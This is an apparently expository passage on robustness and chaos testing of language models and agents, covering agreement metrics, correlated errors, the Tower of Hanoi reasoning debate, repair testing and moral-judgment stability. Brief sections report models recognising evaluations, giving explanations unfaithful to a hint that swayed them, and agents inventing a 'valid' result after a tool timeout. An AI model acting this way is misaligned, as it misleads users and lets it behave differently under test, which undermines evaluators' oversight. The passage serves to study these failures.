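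The software that runs a model can also cause failures unrelated to the model's decisions. When Woo and colleagues ran Kraishan's tasks on Llama 3.1 8B, three widely used programs for running open models could not read some of the model's tool calls or rejected its conversation history. Agreement between the final states and the expected ones was 0.34 to 0.41 on these programs, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the researchers' own program. A tester who used only one of the three might have blamed the model's reasoning for the low scores.

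Changing the model and the software separately shows which matters more for a given fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* did this for groups of agents whose messages were lost or damaged. Changing how the agents were connected rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while changing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. Different connections may give an agent another way to get the information in a message that never arrives, which a better model alone cannot do.

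By this standard, a timeout mostly tests retry logic, which ordinary software can handle without a model. A missing tool tests planning if there is another way to do the task, and otherwise tests only whether the agent admits that it cannot do it. Wrong values and partial results test reasoning when they conflict with something the agent has already seen. A false report of success mainly tests whether the agent checks its work, and tests reasoning once the agent has checked. The cut-off replies in AgentChaos mostly test the surrounding software, because the fault occurs after the model has written its answer.

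## Comparing how far systems diverge

A tester comparing two systems can ask whether they give different answers, whether the same disturbance changes one system's answers more than the other's, and whether they fail on the same items. Each question needs its own measure. Two systems can give identical answers to the original questions but very different ones when an irrelevant sentence is added. Two equally accurate systems can share all of their mistakes or none of them.

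### Agreement between answers

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two systems give the same answer. In this invented example, systems A and B each answer 100 yes/no questions:

| | B: yes | B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **A: yes** | 65 | 15 |
| **A: no** | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 70 questions, which sounds like a lot. But each system says yes 80 times, and two systems that did so at random would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore close to zero:

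(0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.06.

A's answers barely help predict B's. If each system had said yes only 50 times, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 70 matches would have given a kappa of 0.4. Lower chance agreement probably also explains part of the fall in agreement from 73% to 59% when Elkins and Chun added "not" to their proposals, because the converted answers moved closer to an even split.

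### Distributions of answers

Two systems that each answer yes to a question half the time behave identically on it, yet if each is run once, their answers will differ half the time. A tester can avoid counting this noise as a difference by running each system many times and comparing the distributions of answers.

Jensen–Shannon divergence does this. Let *P* and *Q* be the two distributions and *M* their average. The entropy *H* measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is, and equals −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer. The divergence is

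*H*(*M*) − [*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)] / 2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the systems' answer distributions are the same and 1 if the systems never give the same answer. Suppose one system says yes 90% of the time and the other 50%. The distributions are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and their average is (0.7, 0.3). The two systems' entropies are 0.469 and 1 bits, with a mean of 0.735. The entropy of the average distribution is 0.881 bits, so the divergence is 0.881 − 0.735, or about 0.15 bits. Some papers report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would be 0.38 here.

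*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of what comparing only the models' most likely answers would miss. In the first, two models assign probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to the same two answers, so their top answers differ even though the divergence between them is only 0.0003 bits. In the second, the probabilities are (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49), which give the same top answer but a divergence of 0.27 bits.

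The tester should calculate the divergence for each question and then average the results. Two systems that say yes to opposite halves of a test have the same overall distribution, so pooling the questions would hide a total disagreement. Small samples inflate the measured divergence. Two identical systems that say yes to a question half the time would show a divergence of about 0.04 bits on average if the tester ran each only ten times.

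### Change from each system's own baseline

To find out which system a disturbance affects more, the tester has to measure how much each system's answers change from its own undisturbed ones. Comparing only the disturbed scores would mostly show which system was better to begin with.

Which system appears to diverge more can depend on the scale. Suppose adding an irrelevant sentence to the prompts lowers A's accuracy from 96% to 92% and B's from 60% to 50%. B loses more percentage points, ten against four, but A's errors double while B's rise by only a quarter. Percentage points are probably the better choice for someone who cares how many extra mistakes users will see, but the tester should pick the scale before looking at the results.

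Comparing two systems requires estimating the difference between their losses, with its own margin of error. Testing each system separately and comparing the verdicts is a common mistake. If A loses 8 points and B loses 5, each with a margin of error of 6, only A's loss is statistically significant. But the difference between the losses is 3 points, with a margin of about 8.5 if the two estimates are independent, which is no evidence that the systems differ. Giving both systems the same items and variants usually narrows this margin. One variant is rarely enough, since Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt can reorder a ranking.

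If the tester compares flip rates instead of accuracy, they also need to measure a separate noise floor for each system. Otherwise the more erratic system will look more brittle.

### Comparing paths as well as answers

An agent can reach the same result by a worse process. For example, an agent that normally reads the fare rules before booking a flight might skip them when the customer words the request differently. If it books the same flight both times, comparing only the final bookings will not reveal the skipped step.

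Zhang and Guo (2026), in *AgentDiff*, compared both answers and paths. They ran ten models on original questions and five kinds of variant, and counted how often each model's answer differed from its original one, regardless of correctness. Two kinds of variant changed the wording, through paraphrases or synonyms. The other three changed the order, changed the layout, or added an irrelevant sentence. Among variants that altered a similar amount of text, wording changes altered the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the other changes did. Wording changes also altered answers more often in 64 of the 68 combinations of model, benchmark and set-up.

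To compare reasoning paths, Zhang and Guo aligned the steps of the original and altered runs of an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B, and measured how similar the written reasoning was at each step. Rewording left the agent's first action intact, but from the second step on, it reduced similarity more than a change of presentation did, by an extra 5.6 points at step two and 9.3 at step three. They call this "stealth divergence" because anyone who monitored only the first action would miss it.

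The drift seems to have had little effect on Qwen2.5-14B's answers. Changes in wording altered the final answer only about one percentage point more often than changes in presentation did. Text similarity is also an imperfect measure of how similar the reasoning is, since a model may simply repeat the new words in the question.

The 19.7-point gap is uncertain too. A 3-billion-parameter model wrote the paraphrases and a 7-billion-parameter model checked them, while fixed rules produced the other variants, so faulty paraphrases may account for some of the gap. When a different model re-judged 1,486 of the decisions, it agreed with the original judge at a kappa of only 0.50, and the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations.

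The approach is still useful for comparing two agents. Evaluators can better compare them by measuring how soon and how far each agent departs from its own original path, then subtracting the departure between two of its unaltered runs. Comparing the agents' reasoning directly would be uninformative because their writing styles differ. Tool calls are easier to compare than prose because two calls either have the same arguments or they don't.

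### Failing on the same items

In another invented example, systems A and B answer 100 questions with four options each. Both get the same 70 right, only A gets another 10 right, and only B gets a different 10 right. Both get the last 10 wrong, and they choose the same wrong option on five of those.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (70 + 5) / 100 | 75% |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 5 / 10 | 50% |
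| Error correlation | (0.10 − 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) | 0.375 |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) | 0.28 |

Each system is wrong 20% of the time, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4 questions instead of 10. The error correlation measures this excess, but it treats two different wrong answers as the same failure. The chance-adjusted measure, which Goel and colleagues proposed, counts them as a disagreement. Its chance level of 0.653 is how often two independent systems with the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options. If the models' probabilities for each option are available, the measure uses those instead of single answers.

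Real models share many of their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. In that set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer almost every time, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

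More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and architecture. Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. This is worrying if it means better models share blind spots, but there are other possible explanations. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so independent models, or independent people, would choose them more than a third of the time.

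Mistakes in the answer key can also produce the trend. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, and two good models answer those 30 questions correctly but each independently get 5% of the rest wrong. The marking software would mark both models wrong on about 32 of the same questions, and they would have given the same answer on about 31 of those. The fewer real mistakes a model makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from mistakes in the key.

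Choosing a different family of models is less help than it sounds. As Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out, the share of items on which two systems are both wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the error rates and *ρ* is the error correlation. In the example above this gives 0.04 + 0.06 = 10%. Cutting the correlation by a third, to 0.25, lowers the share to 8%, but halving both error rates lowers it to 4.4%. Gorbett and colleagues saw this in practice when they trained simple classifiers to read truth judgments from the internal activations of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier shared errors did not fall at all.

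Comparing systems two at a time can also understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), 67 models answered 330 competition maths problems, and all of them failed on 17, compared with about eight predicted from the correlations between pairs. A problem that every model fails may be very hard or have a wrong answer key, so it is worth checking by hand.

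### What disagreement and agreement show

If two systems disagree about a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement is an easy way to choose which answers to inspect. In the four-option example, a person who checked the 25 questions on which the systems disagreed would find 15 of each system's 20 mistakes. The disagreements alone don't show which system is wrong, since A is right on ten of those questions, B on ten and neither on five. Each system's other five mistakes are shared and fall among the 75 questions on which the systems agree, so this check would miss them.

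Agreement among more systems is more convincing only if their errors are fairly independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of effectively independent votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average error correlation. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, but people disagreed a lot on a third of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

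A smaller test by Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that models from different companies made some of the same mistakes on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and picked the same wrong option on ten of them, where chance would give about five. The result was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7. Shared training data is a plausible cause, but the agreement could also come from flawed or misleading questions, and Ding notes that some of the questions may be flawed.

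Inverted variants can expose some shared mistakes without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater, they must share an error. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements two models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. Contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. The method misses the rest because two models that both accept the false statement and reject the true one are consistent.

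### Opinion fuzzing

In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program many varied inputs to see what breaks. *Opinion Fuzzing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar method for questions of judgment. The tester puts one question to several models, in several phrasings, and asks each model to answer from several perspectives, such as an expert's and a sceptic's. The aim is both to average the answers and to find out what makes them vary.

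In the post's hypothetical example, models estimate the probability that US solar capacity will exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030. Combining 20 phrasings, five models and four personas gives 400 queries. The median answer might be 62%, with most answers between 35% and 85%. Asking whether the target is "achievable" might raise estimates by 12 points, or GPT-5 might give only about 45% when it answers as a policy analyst. At the prices in the post, 400 short queries cost from 11 cents with DeepSeek V3.2 to $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5. In a more speculative version, a model runs 50 broad queries, looks for anomalies, and uses 300 more queries to investigate them.

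Averaging over runs and models has some support from forecasting. The post reports that 76% of prize winners in one AI forecasting competition in late 2024 repeated their queries and took a mean or median. Using personas is more doubtful, because a model that answers differently as a sceptic may just be following instructions, so the tester should not count that difference as brittleness. With only one query per combination, the tester can estimate the average effect of a phrasing or a model, but can't tell whether one odd answer is due to chance.

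The post goes too far in suggesting that the process yields a "more calibrated estimate" of 55% to 65%. Calibration means that events given a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, and establishing that requires comparing estimates with real outcomes. According to the post itself, models with similar training may cluster tightly around a wrong answer.

### What to hold equal

A fair comparison uses the same items, variants, number of runs, settings, reasoning budget and system prompt for both systems, and the same rules for handling refusals and unreadable replies. Some of these are hard to equalise.

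**Settings.** Not every provider lets customers choose the temperature. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models at a temperature of 1, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran at a fixed default. The researchers could rerun only the other two at zero, and those models' results hardly changed. Testers should also record the exact model version. Ding couldn't recover the versions behind the study's main results and had to repeat part of the experiment with a known version.

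**Reasoning budget.** An equal token limit can favour the system that writes less. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open models limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama 3.3 70B beat gpt-oss-20b by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but from 512 tokens on, gpt-oss-20b had the highest score. Even at 4,096 tokens, the limit cut off Qwen3-32B on 59.7% of graduate-level science questions and Llama 3.3 70B on 0.5%. On competition maths at the same limit, gpt-oss-20b led overall, but Qwen3-32B led on the problems that all four models finished. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they measure different things. The overall score measures what a model can do within the limit, while the score on finished problems is closer to what it can do with enough tokens, though those problems tend to be easier.

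Reasoning settings with similar names aren't equivalent across systems. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a test of whether models recognise insincere politeness, moving from no reasoning to maximum reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 10 points but had no clear effect on Qwen3.8-Max's. The safest approach is to compare systems at several reasoning budgets and report the tokens each one used.

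**System prompt.** A system prompt contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Chat apps usually add their own, so a tester who compares two apps is comparing the companies' instructions as well as their models. This comparison is appropriate for someone choosing an app. To compare only the models, the tester should call both directly with the same system prompt.

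**Refusals.** Leaving refusals out of a comparison can hide the difference the tester is looking for. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about renting a room to people of different nationalities with mental health conditions, or working with them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models never refused. Scoring only the answers would have hidden this gap. In a second dataset, a search for "can't" with a straight apostrophe missed 20 refusals that used a curly one, which cut the measured refusal ratio between the two nationalities from 1.76 to 1.15.

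*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong so that a model can't raise its score by skipping hard questions. That makes sense for an exam, but a moral dilemma may have no wrong answer. Recording "yes", "no" and "refused" as separate outcomes works for both, and kappa and Jensen–Shannon divergence apply as easily to three outcomes as to two.

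**Unreadable replies.** Software that extracts answers from replies can favour one system. Chen's first version misstated the accuracy of Llama 4 Maverick by 26 percentage points because its answer extraction handled long replies badly. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, 7% of replies were unreadable, and most of these came from two models. The study's main effect was −0.17 standard deviations without those replies. It would have been −0.025 if they had all gone against the effect and −0.32 if they had all gone with it. A tester can calculate such bounds for any comparison. If the ranking of two systems changes within the bounds, the unreadable replies have to be resolved before the systems can be ranked.

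## Deciding what a failure or a pass means

Like a medical screening test, a chaos test can flag a sound answer or miss a brittle one. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 items on a model that is brittle on 50 of them. The test catches 80% of the brittle items and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brittle** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Sound** | 95 | 855 | 950 |
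| **Total** | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 alarms, 40 (30%) are real. A pass is more reliable, since 10 of the 865 passed items are brittle, but mainly because brittle items are rare. With a model that is brittle on 300 items, the same test would raise 310 alarms, of which 240 (77%) would be real, and 60 of its 690 passes would be wrong. As models improve, a growing share of the alarms from an unchanged test will be false.

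The share of flagged items, 13.5%, also overstates the true rate of brittleness. A tester who knows both error rates can correct it:

(0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05.

The tester can estimate the false-alarm rate by having people check a random sample of alarms and passes. The catch rate is harder to measure, but the tester can instruct a model to mishandle certain wordings and count how many of these known defects the test finds.

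Retesting the 135 flagged items with new variants helps if the false alarms were due to chance. About 32 of the items with real failures and 10 of the false alarms would fail again, so 77% of the remaining alarms would be real. But if half of the false alarms came from flawed items, those items would fail every time, and only 38% of the remaining alarms would be real. Retesting can't filter out flawed items, so someone has to read the items to find them.

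### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known argument over false alarms began in June 2025, when Apple researchers tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A solver that has the method should be able to apply it at any size.

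*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four such puzzles, with 25 attempts at each size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models wrote shorter reasoning even though they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

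*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The experiment included such cases, and every answer to them counted as a failure.

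Lawsen also objected that long solutions run into length limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution takes about 82,000, more than the 64,000 allowed. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer from getting too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves, they were very accurate even with 15 disks.

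This objection is weaker. Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm result and acknowledges that most models collapsed well before the limit. Writing a Tower of Hanoi program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could do it from memory.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They replied that in the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, the models usually made their first wrong move within the first 100, long before they reached their output limit. In River Crossing, most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

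Such early errors are good evidence against length limits as the cause, but occasional slips would produce them too. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move wrong 1% of the time. Its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost zero with ten. Its reasoning would seem to collapse at about eight disks, although its error rate per move is the same for every size of puzzle.

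In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that slips of this kind explain most failures on long tasks. They tested execution alone by having models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, which requires no planning. Without step-by-step thinking, Qwen3-32B made almost no errors on the first step, but fewer than half of its totals were still free of errors after 15 turns. GPT-5 with thinking could carry out more than 2,100 steps, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4.

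Slips don't account for all of the Apple results. A model with a 1% error rate per move would solve an 11-move River Crossing puzzle about 90% of the time, and slips don't explain why models write less on harder puzzles.

### What the reruns found

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross and one pair can return, repeatedly, until everyone is across after 197 trips. The model had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

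For the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long. It still failed with about eight disks or more. This is further evidence against length limits as the cause of the failures, but not against slips, since every batch of moves still had to be right.

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system made a separate call to a model for each move and repeated the call until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of *k* votes picks the right one with probability

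1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the error rate falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million. This tested execution, not planning, but it shows that a system built from language models can handle more than eight disks.

The failures on impossible and overlong puzzles were false alarms. The failures at eight to ten disks were real, but execution errors probably account for many of them. Failures on the small River Crossing puzzles are better evidence that models from early 2025 had trouble planning. Testers have since chosen puzzles more carefully. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only the Tower of Hanoi, because every size has a solution, and stops at eight disks.

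Neither the Apple team nor Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave the puzzles to people. Most people would probably make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and few would conclude from this that people can't reason. Testing people under the same conditions would show whether a failure is peculiar to models. Cheung and colleagues made this comparison for the chatbots' tendency to answer "no".

### Why a brittle model can pass

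Consistency checks miss stable mistakes. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such mistakes in Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles, in which two rows of checkers have to swap sides. The researchers supplied the method and asked for one move at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini was almost always right on most positions, but in the larger puzzles it was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting can't correct such errors. Even with voting, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. Different models mostly had trouble with different positions, so a second model might have caught some of the errors.

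The tester may also never try the disturbance that matters. In the same experiment, GPT-5.2 with voting solved the puzzle in every run with 14 checkers a side, in no run with 15, and in 96% of runs with 16. Anyone who had tested only 14 and 16 would have expected the model to solve the puzzle with 15.

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Kraishan cites earlier experiments in which a hint in the prompt influenced a model's answer, but the model explained its answer on other grounds. If every variant includes a hint toward the right answer, a model that relies on the hint will pass them all. To catch this, the tester needs a variant in which the hint points to a wrong answer.

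**Variants in the training data.** Developers filter exact copies of published test questions out of their training data, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) shows that reworded copies remain. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, they found at least one training example that posed the same task in other words or revealed the solution. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of such copies.

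They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half it had not seen. When the copies made up only four in 10,000 training examples, about the natural rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on a related benchmark stayed flat, but this comparison is weak because Olmo 3 was close to guessing there. Publishing half of a set of variants and keeping the other half secret may therefore not be enough protection.

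*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell evaluations from real use in 746 transcripts. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's range, the newest model did best.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence on behaviour as mixed. In one experiment with open reasoning models, saying that they were in a test had little effect on what they did, while in another it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Even so, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise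 the evaluation.

Chaos tests compare two versions of the same question, which partly protects the results when a model detects that it is being tested. If it detects a test in both versions, much of the effect should cancel. The effect won't cancel if the disturbance gives the test away, as an out-of-place sentence about sleeping cats might. The model could then answer more carefully than usual, which would hide its brittleness. An agent could also act less carefully after detecting that the booking system is fake, which would produce a false alarm.

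### Retesting after a repair

After a repair, the tester should first repeat the fault that caused the failure. *AgentCheck* automates this. It records all tool responses in a normal run, replays them with one altered, and repeats the same alteration after the repair. It reports that the repair worked if every check that previously failed now passes.

The unrepaired system needs a second run too. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that all 95 false alarms were due to chance. If the tester reran the 135 flagged items without changing anything, about 94 would pass, so a useless repair would seem to have fixed 69% of the failures.

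AgentCheck's results with Llama 3.3 70B show that a repair can fix one kind of failure without fixing another. With software that automatically retried failed calls, the agent handled all ten timeouts properly, up from three. When a tool returned out-of-date information, the agent passed four of ten tests without repairs and three or four with each repair. Adding all the repairs at once lowered the timeout score from ten to six, so a tester should also test repairs in combination.

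Even the perfect score for timeouts is weak evidence about the model. In one case, a schedule-checking tool timed out, and the agent told the user that the schedule was valid. With the repair, the software called the tool again, and the agent never saw the timeout. If the second call had also failed, the agent might have invented an answer again.

Retrying also raised the score for denied permissions from three to ten. Retrying does not remove a real denial, so the simulated one probably disappeared on the second call.

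The next step is to test the repair on new variants of the failed case. In one AgentCheck scenario, the agent had to give India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion instead of the current 1.43 billion. Three of five agents presented the old figure as current. The tester should try a repair for this on an old exchange rate, a reply that gives its date in a different place, and a reply that is old but still correct. Because training on one set of variants can raise scores on similar ones, some of the new tests should come from a different source. The tester should also rerun cases that used to pass, in case the agent now rejects good data.

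Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) tried a more ambitious repair in *PALADIN*. They trained open models on more than 50,000 example runs in which tools failed and the agent recovered. When a tool fails, the trained agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the advice attached to it. The abstract reports that the recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.86%, but the results table gives 89.68%, for Gemma 3 12B.

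The training accounts for only part of the result. Without the stored examples, the trained Gemma model recovered only 61.4% of the time. A comparison agent that chose from a list of suitable recovery actions, with a second model to point out errors, recovered 76.34% of the time.

It is also unclear how well the repair generalises. Vuddanti and colleagues report that PALADIN kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on unfamiliar tools. They also describe a separate test with new kinds of error, but the recovery rates they give for it match the main results for all four models, so those figures may not come from a separate test. GPT-5 also simulated the tools, wrote the recovery steps for training and graded the results, so the agents may partly have learned to do what GPT-5 scores highly. A stronger check would use real tools and compare the final records with the correct ones.

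### Cutoffs for release

A company may want to require that a model pass a chaos test before it goes into use. It can't require zero failures, because a test that wrongly flags 10% of sound items will flag some in any large set. A round pass mark such as 90% also needs a justification. Elkins and Chun label a score below 0.2 "robust", but the label only describes how much a model's answers vary and doesn't show how much harm that variation would do.

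A cutoff is easier to defend if it is based on the harm failures would do. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, and the database silently returns a wrong amount for 50 of them. Each wrong refund costs the company $80 on average, and the company will accept losses of $800 a month. That allows ten wrong refunds, so the agent may miss at most 20% of the wrong amounts.

The cutoff in the test has to be stricter than the miss rate the company will tolerate, because a worse agent could pass by luck. An agent with a true miss rate of 20% has less than a 5% chance of missing 13 or fewer of 100 tests, so the company should allow at most 13 misses. It should set that number, the faults and the number of runs before it sees any results.

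Each serious kind of fault needs its own cutoff. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 105 of AgentCheck's 120 scenarios, or 87.5%, enough to meet an overall cutoff of 85%. But it passed 39 of the 40 scenarios in which a tool call failed and only 29 of the 40 in which the tool returned bad data. A company whose databases are often out of date should care mostly about the bad-data result.

If the harm is hard to price, the company can compare the new system with the older model or person doing the job now and require that it be no more than slightly worse. This helps because the company already knows how often the current system causes trouble.

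All of these cutoffs depend on the assumption that failures in the test predict failures in use. AgentCheck and PALADIN don't test that assumption, and neither do Kraishan's trials, which took place in simulated environments. They measure how agents handle faults, using faults and fault rates that the researchers chose. The assumption is open to some doubt, since Akimitsu found no link between accuracy and robustness, and Fluri and colleagues found that a model could improve on one consistency test without improving on another. To check whether a score predicts failures in use, a company could record the score for each version of a system before release and then count the failures per thousand real tasks. It would need to audit a random sample of finished tasks as well as complaints, because customers may never notice a silent fault.

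## Why stability is not a moral grade

A model that always endorses torturing prisoners for fun can get a perfect score for stability. It gives the same verdict however the question is worded, and when asked whether the guards should refrain, it answers no, which is consistent with its other answers.

Inverting all of a model's moral verdicts leaves its stability score unchanged. If the model used to endorse an act with probability *P* under some phrasing, the inverted model endorses it with probability 1 − *P*. The Syntactic Variation Index, the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates, becomes

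(1 − min *P*) − (1 − max *P*) = max *P* − min *P*,

which is what it was before. Flip rates and noise floors don't change either. These tests therefore give a kind model and its cruel opposite the same score.

Real models that follow different but defensible policies can also get similar coherence scores. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested models as onboarding agents for a financial company. A prospective customer asked how the company used personal data, and the company had told the agent to link to its online policy rather than explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always explained anyway, while Kimi K2.6 followed the company's instruction 85% to 90% of the time. Claude scored 0.81 for coherence and Kimi scored 0.80.

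### Verdicts on everyday conflicts

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 dilemmas from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash altered each dilemma in eleven ways, and four other models gave 129,156 judgments of the altered versions. A model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The researchers counted a flip when a model's verdict on an altered version differed from its majority verdict in three runs on the original.

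| Model | Surface edits | Persuasive additions | New point of view | Three reruns not unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| **All four** | **7.5%** | **10.8%** | **24.3%** | **8.3%** |

Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use the last column as their noise floor and conclude that the effects of surface edits mostly stay within it. That floor is too high for this comparison because it measures how often three runs of the original fail to agree, while each altered version ran only once. With two possible verdicts, a fourth run of the original would differ from the majority of the first three only a third to two-thirds as often as three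 runs fail to agree. The comparable floor is therefore about 3% to 5.5%, so surface edits probably did change a few verdicts.

Changing the point of view flipped far more verdicts, but the narrator's voice may not be the main cause. Retelling the story in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts. Another version stayed in the first person but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?", and it flipped 21.3%. Both versions also came with different instructions for the model. A driver can be at fault for a collision without being an asshole, so some models may have been answering a different question.

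Changing only the instructions also had a large effect. On 100 of the original dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than anything else they varied. But they chose these 100 dilemmas so that four verdicts were equally common, whereas more than half the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts were by far the most stable, so the smaller sample exaggerates the effect of the instructions.

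### A company's name and a crime

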